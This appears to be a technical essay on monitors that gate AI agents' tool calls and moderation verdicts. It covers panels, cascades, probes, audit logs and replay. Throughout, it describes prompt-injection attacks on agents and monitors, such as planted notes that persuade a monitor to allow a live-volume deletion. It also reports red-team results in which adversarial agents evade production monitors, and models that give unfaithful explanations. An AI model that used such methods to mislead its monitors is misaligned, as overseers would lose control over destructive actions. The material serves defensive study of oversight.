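Results in content moderation are mixed. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that a majority vote of five models agreed slightly less with human labels on harmful election posts than the comparison without a majority vote. Pinterest had better results, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). In one policy area, a majority vote of three frontier models raised as few false alarms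 as the two most cautious models and found 3 and 9 percentage points more of the violations than they did. The third model found more violations than the majority vote, but its false-alarm rate was 6 points higher, which would outweigh the extra detections when violations are rare. Pinterest uses these labels to estimate how much violating content people see, not to enforce its policies.

### When a second opinion helps

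Much of the enthusiasm for panels comes from a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which found that several smaller models from different families judged text better than one large model, at lower cost. According to Kohli, this doesn't conflict with the newer results because the 2024 study compared panels with a typical judge, while Kohli compared them with the best one. Jha makes the same point about an earlier monitoring study by Koran and colleagues, in which 94.6% of varied five-monitor panels beat a single call to a larger model at about the same cost. Jha's own panels also improved detection by about half compared with an ordinary starting prompt.

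An operator needs labelled cases to find the best monitor. One who has none, or whose cases change often, may reasonably use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a poor monitor. If labelled cases are available, the operator should test the panel against its best member at the same false-alarm rate before paying for the extra calls.

Panels have a better chance of outperforming a single monitor when their members see different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on payments proposed by an agent. Each of four small models checked payments separately against three records (the invoice email, the company's own vendor record and the vendor's portal), which made twelve monitors. Many test cases included attempts to mislead the monitors into approving a fraud or blocking a correct payment.

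Zanolini compared rules that count approvals with a source rule, which allows a payment only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different records. Both kinds of rule let through equally few frauds, but the best approval-counting rule blocked 7.4% of the correct payments, while the source rule blocked 0.9%. Four approvals based on the same forged invoice are no stronger evidence than one, but monitors that read separate records are much less likely to all be wrong.

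The source rule reached its limit in one test condition, where nearly all the monitors rejected correct payments and those that approved them had all read the same record. No voting rule could both release the correct payments and stop a fraud that relied on a forged copy of that record. Adding a thirteenth monitor, ordinary code that compares the payment's fields with the vendor record, solved the problem for the attacks in the test. The code can't misread a sentence, but it will still give the wrong result if the vendor record is wrong.

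PocketOS could have applied the same principle to the deletion of its volume. One monitor would have read the user's request and judged whether it authorised deleting anything, and code would have queried Railway for the volume's contents. The gate would have held the call if either check found a reason to stop. If one language model had misjudged the user's consent, two more reading the same request would probably have made the same mistake.

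A probe, which is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, offers another kind of evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's successor to the system of Sharma and colleagues, combined a probe with a small text classifier and found that far fewer attacks succeeded against the pair than against either one alone. Combining two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe was trained on the same data as the text classifiers, so the benefit seems to come from reading activations. A probe requires access to those activations, which a company doesn't have for most models it rents through an API.

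### Cascades

A cascade saves compute by running a lightweight monitor on every case and passing only some cases to a monitor that needs more compute. If the first monitor passes on the cases it flags, and the gate blocks only those the second monitor also flags, the cascade makes the same decisions as a rule that requires both monitors to flag a case, but with fewer calls. *Agentic Security* shows that, if the monitors' errors are independent, the share of harmful cases caught under this rule is the product of the shares each monitor catches alone, and the false-alarm rate is likewise the product of their individual rates.

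If a block requires both monitors to flag a case, and their errors are independent, two of the monitors from the earlier example would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of harmful cases and flag 0.01% of harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.2%, this would raise the share of correct blocks from 15% to 94%. If the monitors' errors instead had a correlation of 0.391 on both harmful and harmless cases, the share would be only about 30%. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model are likely to fail on the same inputs, and that in the extreme case the second call only adds delay. Hossain and colleagues found that judges made from the same model shared slightly fewer errors than judges made from different models on one dataset, but considerably more on another.

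The second monitor, which is more expensive to run, checks only the cases the first one flags, so the first should err toward flagging. Suppose the first misses 2% of harmful cases and flags 8% of harmless ones, while the second still misses 10% and wrongly flags 1%. Again assuming independence, the cascade misses 11.8% of harmful cases and flags 0.08% of harmless ones, and the second monitor runs on about 8% of cases. Measurements of auto mode's two stages show the same tradeoff, with fewer false alarms and more misses.

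That trade-off suits sanctions but is dangerous for destructive commands. To protect a database, the operator would have to reverse the cascade, so that the cheaper monitor's blocks are final and the more expensive monitor reviews the calls it allows. Either monitor could then stop a call. Because nearly all calls are harmless, the expensive monitor would still have to review almost all of them, so the operator could afford this only for a small group of calls, such as deletions.

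Many cascades let the cheap monitor decide clear cases in both directions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) was the first work to put probes in front of language model monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two thresholds for requests that might help with cyberattacks. The system allows a request if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, blocks it if the score is at or above the upper one, and asks a language model about the rest. A high probe score is enough to block a request, so the monitors don't all have to agree. In Google DeepMind's tests, the system sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The team also reports a probe-and-Flash cascade that beat Flash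 alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

A larger monitor may do no better on a case that a smaller one is uncertain about, so uncertainty isn't always the best reason to call it. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine report on a wrist scan. A probe for detecting high-stakes conversations correctly scored it 0.05. A system that treated the cases nearest the middle of the probe's ranking as the most uncertain sent the report to a larger model, which wrongly scored it close to 1. The researchers trained another small probe to predict how much the larger model would improve on the first probe's score, and called the larger model only when the predicted gain was high enough. With calls allowed on up to 35% of cases, this raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over choosing cases by uncertainty.

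When the second model was weaker than the probe, using the model's score instead of the probe's often made the result worse. An operator should therefore test the expensive second model on the cases that would reach it, because it may perform much better on average across all cases than on those.

Pona and colleagues set their threshold with Learn then Test, which can limit either the share of costly calls or the error rate of the whole cascade. The same approach works for a panel. If the operator labels cases and records what the complete system does with each one, the resulting bound includes errors the monitors share, so the operator doesn't have to assume that the monitors are independent.

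## How can the judged material tamper with the verdict?

A monitor reads its case as text, and the agent or user it is judging usually wrote some of that text. So the monitor can be a target of prompt injection, which is text planted to steer the model that reads it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent. A well-built website can pass a visitor's input to its database in a form that the database never executes. A language model has no such protection, because it predicts each token from all the text before it, whether it came from the operator or from a stranger. David C thinks developers may never fully solve the problem and advises them to make attacks less likely and limit the damage.

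### Injection aimed at the agent and at the monitor

An attacker who targets the working agent wants it to act against its user. For example, text planted on a web page might get PocketOS's agent to try to delete the volume. The monitor can still block the deletion because the user never asked for it, even if it has no information about the page.

An attacker who targets the monitor wants a wrong verdict. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The model has no tools to misuse, so the attack works only by changing its judgement.

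To get a harmful action past a gate, an attacker may need both to steer the agent with planted text and to mislead the monitor. An agent that resists planted text may still have a monitor that is easy to mislead, and the reverse is also possible, so a test of one kind of attack is weak evidence about the other.

### What an attacker may try to change

| Target | What the attacker wants | Main defences |
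|---|---|---|
| The verdict | The monitor chooses the wrong label | Withholding untrusted text, training, fixed rules |
| The score | The number crosses the gate's threshold | The same, plus a threshold with a wide margin |
| The text that code reads as a verdict | The gate acts on words that weren't the monitor's answer | Label probabilities, a separate verdict field |
| The arrival of a verdict | The monitor runs out of time or gives an unreadable answer | Length limits, a safe default |

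An attack can succeed by moving the monitor's score to the wrong side of the threshold, even if the monitor still describes the action as risky. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes one study in which judges that scored each text separately, as most monitors do, were much easier to mislead than judges that compared two texts.

Material that prevents the monitor from returning a verdict gets an action past a gate that fails open, and can block someone else's legitimate work if the gate fails closed. Very long material can cause this, so the first version of Codex's monitor, described in *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, shortened long transcript entries and proposed actions and marked each cut. But the missing text may be the dangerous part, so the gate should hold an irreversible action if the monitor has seen only part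 of it.

### False blocks aimed at an innocent party

An attacker can also use any of these attacks to get something harmless blocked. Someone who wants a rival's account suspended might try to get the monitor to count a stranger's words as evidence against the rival. An operator can limit this by having code check who wrote each passage the monitor quotes as evidence. If the account's owner didn't write the passage, it shouldn't count towards a sanction.

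The risk grows when a monitor stores earlier cases. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for attackers who split a harmful task among several accounts so that each part looks harmless. It groups similar sessions from different users, and once a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its most suspicious sessions together. In an earlier version, ambiguous examples stayed in the memory too long and caused many false alarms. Removing duplicates and passing on only the most suspicious examples reduced them. These false alarms were accidental, but a shared memory means that one user's text can affect the verdict on another. The operator should therefore require evidence from an account itself before sanctioning it.

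A false block can also prolong an attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes a test in which an outside researcher's injection got past auto mode. In a few runs, auto mode then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the malicious program.

### Keeping untrusted text from the monitor

Text that the monitor never reads can't bias its verdict, which is one reason auto mode withholds tool output and the agent's own prose from the monitor. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send secret settings to an outside address. The monitor doesn't see the file, but it sees the agent's attempt to send the secrets and can block it because the user didn't request it.

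The agent still has to read the file, so Anthropic protects the agent separately. A probe scans tool output for signs of injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the text. To succeed, planted text must lead the agent to make a call despite the warning, and the monitor, which has not read the text, must accept that call.

Withholding text can't close every route an attacker has to the monitor, because the monitor has to see the proposed call, and an attacker who controls the agent chooses what the call contains. It is also much less useful for judging people's conduct, because a platform can't hide a user's message from the monitor that has to judge it.

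### Marking where each passage came from

Codex's monitor reads tool output, which gives it more facts but also exposes it to more hostile text. In an early version of the monitor's prompt, OpenAI instructed it to treat the transcript and the proposed action as untrusted evidence and to ignore any instructions in them. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, a code change by Cunningham, kept the agent's justification for a request in its own field of the structured description and stopped repeating it as loose context. This makes the monitor less likely to treat the agent's argument as established fact.

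Codex also marks approvals by their origin. When a user overrides a denial, Codex inserts a marker for that exact action, and the marker carries the developer's level of authority. A web page's claim that the user has approved something would reach the monitor as tool output instead.

Such labels help only if they are accurate. When an agent in Claude Code delegates work to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. The second agent's monitor would then mistake everything the first agent asked for as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task before handing it over, while it is still clear that the first agent chose it, and can refuse the handover. When the second agent finishes, the monitor reviews everything that agent did, in case planted text took control of it, but this second check can only attach a warning to the results.

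David C notes that labeling outside text makes injection harder, but the model can still ignore the labels because it processes them in the same way as the text. Ordinary code can enforce some of the labels. For example, if the monitor has to quote the user's permission in its form, code can check that the quotation comes from one of the user's messages and reject a permission that appears only in a file or web page.

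### Protecting the verdict itself

Some gates search the monitor's reply for a word such as "SAFE". If the monitor quotes that word from the judged text while reaching the opposite verdict, the gate would act on a verdict the monitor never gave.

An operator can avoid this by reading label probabilities instead of searching free text. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes this way of judging, in which the software scores every permitted label and chooses the highest:

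verdict = the permitted label y with the largest p(y | case, policy)

The gate reads the verdict from the probabilities the model gives to the permitted labels. It doesn't search the reply's text, so it can't mistake a label quoted from the judged material for the answer. Auto mode's quick filter has a similar advantage because its answer is a single token. The gate should also add up the probabilities of all the permitted labels before rescaling them. If they total only a third, the model was more likely to write something else, and the gate can treat the case as having no valid verdict.

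When the monitor needs to reason or quote evidence, the verdict should have its own field. Constrained decoding limits that field to the permitted values, and the gate parses only that field, ignoring verdict words elsewhere in the output. The judged material is still part of the monitor's input, but it can't set the field directly.

The monitor's policy needs the same protection. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which small changes to a judge's written criteria lowered its accuracy on harmlessness judgements by up to 27.9%, although the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it. Independent reviewers rated the altered criteria above the originals. An operator should therefore restrict who can edit the policy and test every change on cases from actual use. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings. In Codex, users can write their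 own review policy, but their company's requirements take precedence.

### A valid verdict from a persuaded monitor

A locked format stops forged verdicts, but the judged material can still mislead the monitor. Suppose a planted note claims that PocketOS's live volume is an old copy that nobody needs. If the monitor accepts the claim, it will return a correctly formatted "allow". The gate will verify that the verdict came from the monitor and let the deletion of the live volume proceed.

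The threshold determines how far the attacker has to move the score. Suppose the monitor would normally score the deletion 0.9, and the note lowers the log-odds by 4, which brings the score down to 0.14. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 lets the call run, but a gate with the earlier table's threshold of 0.05 for live-database deletions still holds it. Getting past the 0.5 gate takes a log-odds shift of 2.2, and getting past the 0.05 gate takes 5.1. To have an innocent account with a score of 0.1 erased at the table's threshold of 0.99996, an attacker would need a shift of 12.3.

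Setting thresholds by the harm of each error also makes tampering harder where it would do the most damage, because the score has to move further to change the verdict. But nobody knows in advance how far a text can move the score, so this margin may not be enough. It protects even less if the monitor generates its confidence as text, because a text that sways the monitor's judgment can also make it output any number.

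Adding monitors may help. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, one study found that attackers got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, but past committees of seven different models only 10% to 19% of the time. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and even 10% is too high for an irreversible action. A committee whose members all read the same planted note has the weakness Zanolini found in payment monitors that relied on one forged invoice. Checking a separate record, such as the host's own list of live volumes, is therefore a stronger defence.

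Filters that look for known attack phrases are even weaker. David C warns against relying on them because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

### Training models to resist injection

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models, alongside a group of models trained to defend against it. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and a defender earned one when it resisted the attack and still completed its original task. If defenders had been rewarded only for resisting, they could have succeeded by refusing everything. A monitor trained this way would also need a reward for allowing harmless cases. Otherwise it might learn to block anything that contains suspicious text, which would make it easier to cause false blocks.

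OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Injections hidden in outside content, such as emails and web pages, succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The 3.77% figure is more relevant to a monitor that reads tool output, although OpenAI measured it on models working as agents.

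A low average success rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. At 3.77% per independent attempt, an attacker would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Measured success rates can also rise steeply with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. On a task that used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

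The success rate also depends on the attacker. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of a set of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Willison discusses an email agent that withstood 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this would rule out a success rate above 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers of similar skill using similar methods. Willison agrees that training has made injection much harder, but advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

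### What defenders have measured

Both companies' main published results on injection concern attacks on the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's monitor has a recall of 99.3%, or 90.2% with more categories of harm. These figures measure how well the monitor limits the damage when planted text has influenced the agent, but not how well it resists text written to change its own verdict.

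In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products for Anthropic on 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. Each contained planted text meant to cause irreversible harm, such as a data leak or fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times per configuration.

| Agent | Mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models | Auto mode | 0% (0 of 720) |
| Recent Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
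| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

The result for auto mode is excellent, but the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the monitor had few left to stop. If the 0.09% covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, it amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160.

Codex's result is more informative about its safeguards because many more attacks influenced the agent. The percentages correspond to about 137 successful attacks in Full Access and 42 with Auto-review, a reduction of roughly 70%. The sandbox may account for part of that reduction, because Full Access removes both the sandbox and the monitor.

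The test was also too small to rule out a low success rate. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If repeating a scenario always gave the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 4%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI has since replaced the version of Auto-review that was tested.

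Measurements of attacks on the monitor are rarer and less encouraging. Six testers with full access to the workings of Brown and colleagues' monitor spent two months attacking successive versions of it. In 644 sessions, they tried to mislead the model that compares sessions, for example by making it seem that another check had already approved the activity. The system caught 528 of these sessions (82%) and missed 116, although ordinary attackers would know less about the monitor than these testers did. *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, 2026) found that production monitors failed to block over 55% of a persistent adversarial agent's attacks.

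### Rules that no verdict can override

With miss rates this high, an operator needs protections that still work when an attack gets past the monitor. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do. If PocketOS's agent has no key that can delete a live volume, it can't delete one even when the monitor mistakenly returns "allow".

Some rules that look fixed still depend on the monitor's judgment. If planted text causes the monitor to misclassify an outside address as the company's, auto mode's hard denial for data leaks may not apply. A network block in ordinary code doesn't depend on the monitor's judgment, but it covers only the addresses someone has listed.

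David C also cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that has read a stranger's email, for example, could no longer delete volumes. A gate could apply the same principle to verdicts. Once the agent or the monitor has read outside text, a person would have to confirm any irreversible action the monitor allows. Coding agents read outside text constantly, so this is practical only for a short list of actions.

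For sanctions, the fixed rule has to limit what "block" can do, for example by letting the monitor suspend an account but never delete one. An attacker might still get an innocent user suspended, but the platform could reverse the suspension.

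## What record lets others check a verdict?

A platform can reverse a wrongful suspension only if someone discovers the error. That person needs to know the monitor's input, its output and what the gate did next. Ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed but, as OpenAI points out, not why. Codex can therefore also export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks. When one of OpenAI's own computers raises an alert about Codex, an AI system uses these logs to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from real incidents, and the security team reviews its analysis.

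### One decision, written down

Checking the monitor itself takes more detail. If a gate had stopped the PocketOS deletion, its record could have looked like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,817, on 24 April 2026 at 14:02:09 |
| Exact input | Everything the monitor received: instructions, policy, user's messages, proposed call |
| Monitor | Model name with dated version, prompt version 12, decoder always picks the most probable token |
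| Policy | Version 7 |
| Raw answer | The completed form: rule D2, critical, no authorisation, block |
| Label probabilities | Block 0.978, allow 0.012, undecided 0.004, all other words 0.006 |
| Score | 0.988 raw, 0.90 after temperature scaling, 1.8% after correcting for the base rate |
| Threshold in force | 0.01%, for deleting a live database |
| Action taken | Gate version 31 refused the call and named rule D2 to the agent |
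| Override | None |

The record needs the exact input because some monitors, such as Codex's, read only a shortened transcript. An auditor with only the full version couldn't tell whether the monitor had seen a crucial message. Keeping all three forms of the score helps locate an error. If the raw score was sensible and the final one wasn't, the fault lies in the calibration or the assumed base rate.

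When a person overrides a block, the gate should add a new entry with their name, the time, the reason and the exact action they released. If the gate edited the old entry instead, nobody could later see what the monitor had decided. Allowed calls need the same record as blocked ones, because they include the calls the monitor wrongly allowed. The gate should also write its entry before it releases a call, so that a crash can't leave an action without a record.

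### How a hash chain works

Someone could edit the log to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing a single character changes the digest, and finding a different text with the same digest is meant to be infeasible.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, the digest of entry n depends on the previous digest, the entry's number and its contents:

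h_n = SHA-256(h_(n−1), n, contents_n)

Suppose someone changes "block" to "allow" in entry 4,817. An auditor who recalculates the digests from the beginning finds that the entry no longer matches its digest. If the forger replaces that digest too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 4,818. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later digest, which a computer can do quickly if the forger controls the whole log.

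*aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest digest to an outside store that nobody can overwrite. Once an auditor holds the digest of entry 5,000, the operator can't change any of the first 5,000 entries without the auditor noticing. Without an outside copy, the auditor still has to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes. The auditor can also use the copy to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, warns that the chain alone isn't enough to detect this, because a shortened chain is still valid.

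A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete, because every digest still matches if the gate never records a call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 28 invented or missing log entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Mandato* (2026), which adds timestamped checkpoints to such a chain, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can hold only for entries that reached the log.

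PocketOS could close part of this gap by comparing its gate's log with Railway's. Every deletion in Railway's log should have a matching "allow" in the gate's log. A deletion without one would mean the agent had bypassed the gate, for example through the older API endpoint.

### Full records and privacy

The exact input may contain passwords, customer data or private messages. *PerceptFence* logs its decisions without the text on the screen. This keeps that text from being stolen from the log, but it also prevents anyone from using the log to check whether the assistant read the screen correctly.

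*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of each event and lets the operator disclose events one at a time, so someone investigating one suspension doesn't have to see other users' messages. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with digests, and the operator can later reveal a value and prove that it is the original. A plain digest offers little protection for a value such as a phone number, because anyone can compute the digests of all possible numbers and look for a match. The operator should therefore add a long, secret random value before hashing.

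*aiAuthZ* reconciles a user's right to have data erased with a log that nobody may change. It computes each entry's digest from a digest of the input instead of the encrypted input itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted input, keeps everything else and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, and the record still proves that the gate refused a call under rule D2. But nobody can rerun the case without the erased input, so an operator should keep the full input at least until the appeal period ends, and the law may require longer.

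### Why a replay can give a different verdict

An auditor who reruns the monitor with the full input and the same model version may still get a different verdict. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order.

Batching changes a model's logits only slightly, so it changes a token only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, and in all 62 the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed none of the choices.

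One changed token can change everything a model writes after it. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 test questions and counted how many answers went from right to wrong or the reverse. Restarting the software changed 1.38% of the results, and sending the same questions in a different order changed 1.72%. In one word problem, the model inserted an extra word partway through and ended with 13 instead of the correct 26. Turning on features that shouldn't affect the output changed 4.5% to 6.5% of results on long mathematics problems, but at most 0.41% on general-knowledge questions with shorter answers. A monitor that answers with a single token should therefore be easier to replay than one that reasons first.

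Judge models that operators rent from a provider can vary more. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four of them compare replies from different chatbots ten times each, with the model version fixed and no deliberate randomness. Depending on the judge and the test, 0.13% to 9.7% of verdicts differed between two runs. Most comparisons got the same verdict every time, but among those where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed, about 40% of pairs of runs disagreed. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) sent language model judges the same moderation cases again, which are closer to a monitor's work, and 4.0% to 8.6% of the decisions changed. Outsiders can't tell how much of this variation comes from batching.

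Automatic comparisons can exaggerate how often a model's answers change. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied whether batching changes small models' refusals of harmful requests. A manual check confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent changes, which put the true rate at about 0.16%.

An operator who runs the model on its own servers can eliminate the effect with batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Rane got identical text after every restart and reordering with these kernels, which reduced speed by about 4%. In Kadadekar's test on 55 sensitive cases, they reduced changed labels from 22 to zero. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size changed only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, so it proposes rechecking only the near-ties.

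These remedies don't help if the provider replaces the model. When Ayyagari switched the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, about 5 of 45 pairs of chatbots changed places in one ranking. An operator may not notice such a switch if the provider keeps the same model name. Recording the dated version exposes the change but doesn't restore access to the old model. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one became unavailable on the platform during the study. An operator that must be able to replay decisions years later needs a model whose weights it can store.

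A single replay that gives a different verdict is weak evidence of tampering. The auditor should run the case perhaps 20 times. If the monitor returns "block" every time but the log contains "allow", the input, the model or the log has probably changed. If it returns "block" 11 times, the original verdict could almost as easily have gone the other way. That is a strong reason to reopen the case if the verdict closed someone's account.

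### Is the monitor's written reason the cause of its verdict?

An explanation in the raw answer may not be the cause of the verdict, though an auditor will be tempted to treat it as one. Sometimes the explanation even contradicts the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that identify a harmful intent and then label the text safe, or argue that a text is acceptable and then label it unsafe.

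A monitor's verdict may be fixed before it writes its explanation, even when the two agree. This appeared to be true of a small guard model. When Na resampled the model's reasoning, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of texts. A probe's confidence that a text was harmful was also about the same near the start of the reasoning as at the end.

In other tasks, the written reasoning does affect the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a line into the model's reasoning that said to leave out Einstein because the model hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the insertion reduced the share of answers that included the expected name from over 99% to between 8% and 26%. When the researchers asked why the name was missing,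 the replies mentioned the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. They usually gave a harmless, unrelated explanation instead.

Both results can be right. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier studies suggesting that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A guard can often label a short text without reasoning, but a monitor may need several steps to work out what a long script would delete. In that case, the reasoning the monitor wrote at the time is better evidence than an explanation it gives later.

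There is also evidence that explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Other models saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy, but 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong prediction. An auditor can therefore use explanations to look for patterns across many verdicts, but shouldn't rely on one to settle a single case.

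Even a true reason may be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has too much money and already owns a home. Either fact rules the family out, but the model's explanation mentioned only the money. If the family spent it and applied again, it would be refused again. In six of the seven rule systems Arunkumar studied, when several independent reasons applied, fixing only one almost never changed the outcome. The PocketOS call might similarly have broken both the rule on deleting data and a rule against using keys from unrelated files.

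An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites and running the monitor again. For PocketOS, the auditor could add a message in which the user explicitly orders the deletion of that volume. If the verdict remains "block" over several runs, the lack of permission wasn't the only reason for it, and may not have been a reason at all.

Changing an irrelevant detail can also test a judge's explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed the labels on summaries but not the summaries themselves, and the judges' explanations shifted to match the labels. The effect was smaller when the judge had to write down its evidence before scoring and could not edit it afterwards.

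Operators will have to run their own faithfulness tests because, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. Without these tests, a written reason proves only that the monitor produced it and, if the quotation matches, that the quoted passage was in the input.

### Reviewing what the gate blocked and allowed

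Even with a complete log, the operator can't tell how often the gate is wrong. A blocked call never runs, so nobody sees whether it would have done harm, and people seldom examine an allowed call unless something breaks. The operator needs people to review random samples of both blocked and allowed calls. Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the verdict or the stated reason, which could sway them. They can run a blocked command in an isolated copy of the system to see what it changes.

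Suppose PocketOS's gate blocks 57 of the month's 10,000 calls. Reviewers check all 57, a third of the allowed calls with the highest scores, and one in 50 of the rest:

| Group | Calls | Reviewed | Harmful calls found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 57 | 57 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Allowed, higher score | 243 | 81 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Allowed, lower score | 9,700 | 194 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

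An estimated 20 calls were harmful, and the gate missed 3 of them, a miss rate of 15%. The other 40 blocks were false alarms. If the three missed calls all had higher scores, this sample had about a 70% chance of including at least one. A sample of 275 drawn evenly from all allowed calls would have had only an 8% chance.

The estimate is fragile, though, because one harmful call among the 194 sampled with lower scores would have counted as 50 and raised the estimated miss rate to 76%. Even with none found, the 95% confidence limit allows for up to about 150 harmful calls among all the lower-scoring calls. Combining several months of data narrows the range. The operator can also review a larger share of the most dangerous actions. If 200 of the calls are deletions, for example, people can check them all.

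Uneven sampling makes each label less informative about the full set. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had people label 99 of 900 chatbot replies and sampled some groups more heavily than others. After weighting, the 99 labels gave about as much information as 59 from a simple random sample. When two people labelled the same reply, they agreed 79% to 85% of the time, so a second reviewer should check at least some of the cases.

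### Label counts as a cheap warning

Counting how often the monitor uses each label requires no reviewers. Bin Safi had eight models sort 900 replies to harmful requests into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the reference model on 78.0% of the replies but never used the label "comply", which the reference model had used 128 times. It labelled 96 of those 128 replies as evasions and the rest as refusals. These were the cases that mattered most, but the agreement still looked good because most of the 900 replies were clear refusals.

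If PocketOS's monitor normally returns "undecided" about 100 times a month and stops doing so after an update, it is probably guessing in cases it used to leave undecided. Small changes in a monthly count are weaker evidence, because with 57 blocks in a typical month, chance alone can easily move the count by 15 in either direction.

Counts also don't show new errors that are offset by corrections. When Rane stored the model's intermediate results in a less precise format to save memory, 63 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong. Overall accuracy barely moved, so an operator also needs to compare individual verdicts before and after a change.

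### Checks after a change of model or policy

The quickest check is to run the monitor on a fixed set of harmful and harmless cases with known answers. The operator should do this before every change to the model, prompt, policy or serving software, and on a schedule in case the provider changes the model without notice. If OpenAI had tested its July prompt for Codex's monitor on ordinary uploads to private repositories, it would probably have caught the false alarms before release. Nobody should use these cases to improve the monitor, because good results on them would then prove little.

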